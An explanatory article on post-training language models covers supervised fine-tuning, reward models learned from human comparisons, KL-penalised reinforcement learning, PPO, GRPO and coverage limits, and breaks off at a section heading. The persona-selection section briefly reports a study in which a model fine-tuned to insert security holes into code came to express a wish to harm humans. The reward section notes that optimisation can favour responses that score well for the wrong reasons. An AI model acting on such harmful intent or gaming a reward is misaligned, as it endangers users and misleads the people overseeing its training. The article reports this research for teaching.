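# How human preferences, expert rubrics and reward signals turn a pretrained language model into an assistant

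## What a pretrained model does, and what post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers train in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict how existing documents continue. The result is called a base model, which developers then adjust during post-training so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

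In pretraining, the network reads the opening of a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers often repeat this over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The objective doesn't include helpfulness or honesty, but the network still acquires knowledge because it needs it to predict well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, points out that a network can only continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 if it has some procedure for multiplying.

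To produce text, a computer draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This is sampling. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T−1)

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the computer picks each token. At 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities, and close to 0 it nearly always picks the most probable token.

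### One prompt, several kinds of document

The prompt "List three causes of World War I." could appear in several kinds of document. On a school worksheet, the next line is probably another question. In a revision guide it is the three causes, and on a homework-help site it is a username and a date. A base model has learned all of these continuations, and the prompt alone doesn't settle which document it comes from. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026) gave this prompt to Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral. The model produced text like a homework-help site's, with user ID numbers, timestamps from November 2013 and an "Add Yours" link. Other prompts produced series of further questions, or one phrase repeated with small variations.

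Repeated samples from a single prompt can differ just as much. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* gives a made-up example of four samples from a question about the capital of France: a set of multiple-choice options, a list of questions about other capitals, a full sentence with the answer, and the single word "Paris".

These outputs vary, but each is a likely continuation of some document that people write, drawn from a distribution the model learned from such documents. The model produced the New Mexico forum page even at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the randomness from sampling. Making sampling less random therefore doesn't turn a base model into an assistant, because the model still gives high probability to text like the forum page.

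That gives "non-random behaviour" a precise meaning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model puts 30% of its probability on answers to the history question, 45% on more questions and 25% on forum pages. Post-training might raise the share on answers to 98%, most of it on clear and accurate ones. The assistant still samples its responses, so its wording varies from run to run, but less than the base model's.

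*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, shows how a pretrained model and a post-trained version of it respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base then continues with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from that base model, adds only the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

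A developer can make a pretrained model act somewhat like an assistant without further training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Askell and others put fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The text then looks like a transcript of an assistant helping people, so the most probable continuation is more help. Removing the dialogue format can have the opposite effect. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting, it continued the text as if the sentence were a field in a programmer's notebook file. Much of what post-training changes seems to depend on the conversational format.

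### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the assistant's way of responding into the model's weights, so nobody has to supply it in the prompt. Developers collect pairs of prompts and good responses and continue training the model on them. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) includes one such pair from Aya, a multilingual collection that volunteers wrote. The prompt asks in French who wrote the book *La Sagouine*. The response says that Antonine Maillet wrote it in 1971 and adds a sentence about her stories of the Acadians, the French speakers of Canada's east coast.

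The mathematics is the same as in pretraining. For each token of the response y, training raises the probability of that token given the question x and the preceding tokens. Summed over the response, the loss is −log π(y | x), which falls as the demonstrated response becomes more probable. The model learns little from one pair, but over thousands of pairs it learns that an answer follows a question, addresses the person who asked, and then ends.

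How many pairs does this take? Perhaps very few, on the evidence of an experiment from the early ChatGPT period. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform assistant style, and drew the last 50 from an existing set of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses with those of rivals on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, and in 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. (The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright more often than not.)

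This led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. In further tests on a smaller model, filtering for quality and choosing more varied prompts helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did little.

Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning it. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) object that LIMA and its successors mostly tested chat, where a base model mostly needs a change of style. They found that a handful of examples was not enough to reach the best performance on many other tasks. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only the network's output layer and counted any resulting improvement as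 superficial. They found that this retraining was not enough for mathematical reasoning.

Part of this dispute is about words, since "knowledge" and "superficial" had no agreed definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target with the model's help:

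C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or changed weights it contains. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the reported lengths are upper bounds from a search for short programs.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three base models with a minimal prompt scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights. With 151 kilobytes the score was 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on it, which fits Raghavendra's objection that a small sample doesn't exhaust what training can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found the output-layer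 test a poor way to adapt a model, since it gave neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason to call only that layer's contribution superficial.

Full post-training raised SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from a best score of 58.4% to 82.8% on the same problems. It had a larger effect on the number of bits needed to reach a model's best score. The base version of Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, whereas the post-trained models improved little beyond about 10,000 bits. Some of that difference may reflect familiarity with the benchmark, because the post-training data of these models included training material for it.

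The claim that post-training only draws out abilities the pretrained model already has is a decent first approximation for chat and school mathematics, but not much more than that. Marks and colleagues cite one study that supports it, in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another that counts against it, in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect the approximation to become less accurate as developers spend more on post-training.

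### A hypothesis: post-training selects a character

To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments, a network has to model the people in them, including their aims, moods and habits of speech. Marks and colleagues propose a "persona selection" view, in which pretraining produces a large repertoire of such characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

The strictest version treats training as evidence. Write c for a character. The model's distribution is then a mixture,

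π(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c),

and training on a response y raises the weight of every character who would have been likely to give it. This makes a testable prediction, namely that narrow training should spill over into traits that people associate with the trained behaviour. It does. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to slip security holes into code also began to express a wish to harm humans. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had the broad effect. The code itself stayed the same, but writing it on request no longer implies a malicious author.

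Evidence from inside the networks also gives the hypothesis some support, but is far from proving it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotional content in the internal activations of both base and instruction-tuned models, so at least this piece of character modelling comes from pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant a little differently, as assembled from fragments of many speakers, and raises the concern that it may inherit values from those fragments that no developer chose.

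Other results are harder to reconcile with this view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model continued the user's words with the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically produced the two outcomes equally often. In this case, post-training changed text that the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of the view somewhat too strong, and are unsure how fully even the looser one explains assistant behaviour.

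### From imitation to reward

SFT trains a model to imitate example responses, but it doesn't teach the model which of two other responses is worse, and adding more examples doesn't fix this. One prompt in Jurafsky and Martin asks whether garlic, as a natural antibiotic, helps with colds. One response says it can help but may make you stink. Another says it might be one of the best natural antibiotics there is, so it would probably help. Annotators preferred the first. SFT on that answer makes it more probable and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the total probability of all other responses. But the training data don't indicate that the second, overconfident answer is worse than, say, a clumsy but correct one.

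In LIMA, how well the model predicted held-out text did not match the quality of its responses, so Zhou and colleagues chose by hand which saved version of the model to keep.

Judging responses fills the gap, and describing how this works requires three terms. A policy is the model viewed as a distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. A reward is a number that someone or something gives to a response, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. A model grader is a language model that does the scoring; papers also call it a "judge" or "verifier". LIMA used an early model grader in its tests on data quality, where ChatGPT graded each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 repeat the crowd workers' comparisons. On a shared sample of 50, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82%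 of the time.

In SFT, the model learns from responses that somebody else wrote, but with rewards it usually learns from its own samples. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this on-policy learning. Its advantage is that training corrects text the model actually produces, including its characteristic mistakes.

The scores can come from a reward model that developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores can also come from a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code, which gives a verifiable reward. Or a model grader can score responses against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written by an expert, or against general principles written by a company.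 Lambert gives the usual order of stages as SFT, then tuning on preferences, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though current systems often mix and repeat them. The July 2026 edition of Lambert's book also covers on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker one's own samples. SFT tends to come early because a reward can only favour a good response if the model samples one, and a base model that continues prompts as forum pages may produce few.

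## How a reward changes the model's behaviour

In each step of reinforcement learning, the training program samples several responses to each prompt from the current model and collects a reward for each response. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable. The next step samples from the adjusted model, and a run often lasts hundreds of steps.

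Suppose a model answers the earlier question about garlic and colds carefully 20% of the time and carelessly 80% of the time. A careful answer gets a reward of 1 and a careless one gets 0. If two out of eight samples are careful, the average reward is 0.25. The update makes careful answers slightly more probable, say 22%, so the next batch will probably contain a few more of them. The model only gets scores for its own answers, which limits what it can learn from a reward.

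If training went on long enough, the careful answer would end up with nearly all the probability. This is risky because the reward rarely measures exactly what the developer wants, and hard optimisation can favour responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with.

### Trading reward against distance

The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

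J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

This distance is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would seldom produce. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises the distance.

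The objective has an exact solution, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) give in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

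The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*. So the best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, and then rescales them. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, rearranges this solution to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model.)

In the garlic example with β = 0.5, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, for the careful answer and 1 for the careless one. Multiplying by these factors gives 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48 for the careful answer and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the careless one. After rescaling, the careful answer has a probability of about 0.65. With β = 0.2, its factor is about 148 and its probability is about 0.97.

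At β = 0.5, always giving the careful answer scores lower than giving it 65% of the time. The policy that always gives it earns a reward of 1, but its KL divergence is log 5, or 1.61, which multiplied by β gives a penalty of 0.80. Its score is therefore about 0.20, roughly the same as the untrained model's, while the 65% policy scores 0.41.

The notation for the penalty varies between papers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/η, so η is 1/β and a larger η means a weaker penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward by a constant c instead, which gives the same solution with c in place of β.

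Now add a third answer that is better than both, with a reward of 2, but to which the starting model gives a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.5 its probability rises to about 24 in a million, and at β = 0.2 to about 0.07%. At β = 0.05 the formula gives it more than 99.9%, so a small enough penalty would in principle let it win. But the formula takes the reward of every possible response into account, whereas the training program only knows the rewards of responses it has sampled. With eight samples at a time, it would have to return to this prompt 125,000 times, on average, before the excellent answer appeared once. Until then the reward of 2 has no effect. (Training on other prompts may make the answer more likely in the meantime, which turns out to matter.)

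### The policy gradient

A network has billions of parameters, and the training program has to work out how one score should change each of them. For any response, it can calculate the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more probable, written ∇ log π(y | x). SFT moves the parameters in the same direction when it imitates a response. The policy gradient multiplies this direction by how much better than expected the response was:

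∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The baseline b(x) is often an average of the rewards, and the difference r − b is the advantage. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, applies this formula directly. In effect, it is SFT on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its advantage, which can be negative.

Subtracting the baseline makes each gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on every response cancels out. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, an update without a baseline raises the probability of every response in the batch, and which ones gain most depends largely on which ones happened to be sampled.

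The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single score for the whole response raises or lowers the probability of every token. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Over many samples, these accidental effects tend to average out.

### PPO and GRPO

Sampling long responses is expensive, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio ρ, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the program sampled it. With A for the advantage, PPO maximises

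min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" forces the ratio to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the batch stops pushing it up once it passes 0.12, and if the advantage is negative, the batch stops pushing it down below 0.08. When an update has moved the token in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the push in place so that later updates can correct it. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice.

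PPO gets its advantages from a value network, an additional copy of the model that predicts, at each token, the reward the response will receive. This lets PPO assign different credit to different tokens. But the extra network takes up memory, and Lambert notes there are no established best practices for training one from a language model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

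A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, which applies to every token in the response. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the program has generated eight responses whose rewards don't change the model. GRPO therefore needs prompts that the current model gets right sometimes but not always.

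Not everyone agrees that the advantages should be divided by the standard deviation. Dividing roughly triples them when one response in eight is correct, but only doubles them when four are. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the samples agree. Lambert points out that omitting it has a drawback, since a hard problem that the model solved only once may be one of the most valuable to learn from.

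Clipping can also keep a model from learning a rare but important reasoning step, according to Lambert. A token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before it stops contributing to the gradient for that batch. One newer algorithm, CISPO, caps the ratio of new to old probability but still lets every token contribute.

The KL penalty is less common than it used to be. Lambert reports that many developers who train with verifiable rewards turn it off (β = 0). Clipping still limits how far one batch can move the model, but without the penalty, no term in the objective keeps the model close to where it started.

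### Best-of-N selection

A reward can also improve responses without any training. In best-of-N selection, a program samples N responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. For the model that gives a careful answer 20% of the time, the chance of at least one careful answer is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 83% for eight samples and 99% for twenty. Because the model doesn't change, the program has to generate and score N responses to every user's question. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead, and afterwards a single sample should be enough.

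Best-of-N is also a useful yardstick, because it shows what the starting model can already reach. Huang and colleagues define a policy's response coverage as

C = E[ 1 / π(best responses | x) ]

which is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts. Lower is better. A model that gives the best answer 20% of the time has a C of 5. The probability that best-of-N misses every best response is at most C/N, so a model with good coverage needs few samples.

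One would hope that reinforcement learning could do about as well from the same starting model. Huang and colleagues prove that it sometimes can't, because training can make the best response rarer while the average reward goes up. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 10% and a reward of 1, a nearly-as-good answer has 80% and a reward of 0.9, and a bad answer has 10% and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.82. If every response has its own adjustable score in the model, the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to

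π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

This comes to 0.018 for the best answer and 0.064 for the nearly-as-good one, because the second is more common. After rescaling, the nearly-as-good answer gains probability, while the best and bad answers both lose some. The average reward still rises because most of the loss comes from the bad answer.

This goes much further in a case that Huang and colleagues construct. The starting model has a coverage of 6 or better, so best-of-N finds a best response within a few samples. REINFORCE first makes that response's probability exponentially small, then needs exponentially many steps to raise it again. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because its weight β has to be small for the policy to get close to the optimum, and a small β has little effect until the best response's probability is almost zero.

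The proposed remedy is to keep β large and periodically replace the reference model with the current one. If training solved each stage exactly, the policy after t stages would be proportional to π_ref × exp(t × r/β), where π_ref is the original model. Ten stages at β = 0.5 would then produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05, but in ten moderate steps, each of which makes the best response more likely. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already reset the reference model this way. The theorem shows that coverage can collapse, but not how often this happens when developers train real language models.

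### What the starting model has to supply

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows that, in a simplified language model where training changes only the final layer, training needs more rewards when the correct response is rarer at the start. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows roughly as 1/α. If the model gives that response no more often than random guessing would, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

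Suppose a response has twenty tokens with two options for each, and only one sequence is correct. Random guessing finds it about once in a million attempts, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the response. If a checker marks after each token whether the response is still correct, each token takes two guesses on average, or forty in all. Rewards for these intermediate steps are called process rewards, while outcome rewards score only the finished response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that process rewards can remove the exponential growth.

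Clay and colleagues tested the same idea on real models. They trained the models to produce the line from *Forrest Gump* about life and a box of chocolates, because they could measure its probability exactly. In one version, a response earned a reward only if it contained the exact line. In the other, it earned partial credit, which was higher the fewer single-character edits it needed to match the line. The table gives the probability of producing the line before and after training.

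| Model | Before | After, exact match only | After, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B is the largest of these models, so its poor result wasn't due to its size. When the researchers first used SFT to raise its probability of producing the line to 42.8%, reinforcement learning then raised that probability to 100%.

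Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one competition problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Before training, the model solved it 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while adding partial credit for five steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that the coverage limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself, and that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

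The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is less so. The models that learned from partial credit all started above zero, and the one that started at 0.00% learned nothing from it. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from the right answer until it never gave that answer. With partial credit, this version's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the right answer, but the model still never solved the problem. The five steps also came from a known solution to this one problem, so the reward contained much of what the model had to learn, and nobody has such a list of steps for most tasks.

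A model can have the skills a problem requires and still lack coverage of it. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One operation rotates the string, and the other adds three to its first digit. All three models could carry out either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then trained them with GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions, and the two Qwen models stayed at zero. But after SFT on 100 examples of combined operations, one of the two, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6.4% of problems on the first attempt, and GRPO raised that to 45.2%.

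The third model, Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 47.6% without any such examples. Qu found that it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those only once, it succeeded about once in 20,000 samples. Qwen3-1.7B had started at a much higher rate, 0.48%, and made little progress on the film line, so whether a reward can teach a behaviour doesn't depend only on how often the model produces it at the start. All of Qu's prompts used the same two operations, so a lucky success on one probably helped with the others.

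### How much of the change is reweighting?

Lambert uses the term "elicitation view" for the idea that post-training only draws out abilities the base model already has. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team can keep all season while making the car much faster. His example is OLMoE, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when the institute changed only the post-training.

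Some evidence at the level of single tokens supports this view. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the useful changes were few, fell at points where the model had been uncertain, and mostly reordered tokens that the base model already favoured. They then fine-tuned the model only at those points, using its own samples and no reinforcement learning. On mathematics benchmarks, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning with far less computing. They conclude that in this domain training selects among abilities the model already has and doesn't add new ones.

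This fits Qu's results better than it may seem to. Suppose a solution has ten decision points, and the base model picks the right option at each one 25% of the time. It then produces the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises each choice to 90%, the model produces it 35% of the time. Each change only reorders options that were already plausible, but together they lead to a solution that the base model would almost never produce. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, and the question underlies a dispute about how base models compare with trained ones when both get many attempts.

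*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions from several model families before and after training, and finds that the models change how often they use different reasoning strategies. It also proves, for a simplified model, that such a shift can increase or reduce what the model can solve within a fixed number of attempts.

Clay and colleagues gave every response a random score between 0 and 1, so the reward contained no information about which answers were good. When they trained on 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at mathematics, as an earlier study had also found. But OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute that had already gone through SFT, fell from 86% to about 32% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores barely changed. With 10,000 prompts of mixed kinds, all of OLMo's scores collapsed.

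Clay and colleagues explain the results on mathematics prompts by saying that the model's most frequent answers get more rewards by chance. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tended to say, which helps only if that was right. This can't be the whole explanation for an algorithm such as GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward, because frequent answers also get more of the below-average scores. Still, the two models changed in opposite directions under equally meaningless rewards, so the difference must have come largely from the models. A higher score after training therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned anything from the reward.

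## Learning a reward from human comparisons

No program can measure how helpful an explanation is, so for open-ended requests developers ask people to judge responses, then train a reward model to predict those judgements. Usually the rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and recommended checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

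The developer keeps the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, but usually not the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a single choice doesn't show which of these differences mattered to the rater. The reward model has to learn which differences matter from thousands of other choices. It also learns the raters' consistent biases.

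Before collecting comparisons, the developer has to tell raters what "better" means. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to infer what the user wanted, to consider truthfulness and possible harm, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. These criteria conflict when, for example, a user requests something harmful. Labellers put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in those evaluations.

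Raters could instead give each response a mark out of ten, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people were much more consistent when they compared two behaviours than when they scored one. The researchers also tested both methods without human inconsistency, by replacing the human with a program that knew the true score. On simulated robotics tasks, predicting comparisons still worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

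Raters often disagree even when comparing outputs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 77.3% within a separate group who produced no training data, and 73% among researchers in an earlier summarisation project.

This disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose each label is an independent draw from the labellers' opinions. If every pair were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of labellers favour the more popular response, so a perfect reward model would predict 84% of labels. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would predict only 73%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% for other labellers. Their accuracy on the first group could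 therefore have improved by at most about 11 percentage points, and perhaps by almost nothing.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

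Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A reward gap of 0 predicts a 50% preference, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Conversely, if raters choose one response with probability p, the implied gap is log(p / (1 − p)), so a 60/40 split implies a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the result of this formula, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt without changing the result. An answer to a history question that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a poem written for another prompt that scores 2.

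The reward model itself is normally a language model whose last layer, which would predict the next token, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training on a comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the other response being preferred. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

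If raters split 60/40 on many similar pairs, training settles at a gap of 0.41. At that gap, 60% of the labels push it up with strength 0.4 and 40% push it down with strength 0.6, so the pushes cancel. But if raters always choose the same response, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

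A single score also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. A gap of 0.41 between two responses' scores could mean that everyone finds them nearly equal, or that 60% of people strongly prefer one and 40% strongly prefer the other. The policy gets the same rewards in both cases.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

In early work on this method, Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds. A rater could choose either clip, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Meanwhile, the researchers trained a reward model on the answers, trained a policy on the reward model's predictions, and took new clips from the policy's latest behaviour.

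With 700 human comparisons, training on the learned reward nearly matched training on the true reward in the simulated robotics tasks. The method also worked for a task where nobody had a reward to write down: a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons to train language models to summarise text. InstructGPT kept much of their approach, including the pairwise loss, the use of PPO and close contact with labellers, but applied it to a far wider range of requests.

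OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and ability to spot harmful outputs. The contractors received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models, and the contractors wrote others. More than 96% of the data was in English, and nearly half of the customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset asked for new text, such as a story.

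The design had three stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | example responses | a fine-tuned GPT-3 |
| Reward model | 33,000 | rankings of 4 to 9 responses | a model that scores responses |
| PPO | 31,000 | nothing further | InstructGPT |

Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. But pairs from one ranking share many of the same responses, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

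During PPO, a KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model, but performance on several public language benchmarks still fell. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in pretraining updates, without lowering labellers' ratings.

Labellers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. However, it did no better on two tests of social bias and still sometimes accepted false premises in a question.

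The size comparison with GPT-3 shows how much a small model gains from being trained for the task, because GPT-3 was a base model that continued text and most of the prompts were instructions. It doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge. The labellers also judged requests written by other people and could misread what those people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

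Preference training now has a narrower role. Lambert describes it as mostly about style and hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in abilities.

### Training on comparisons directly

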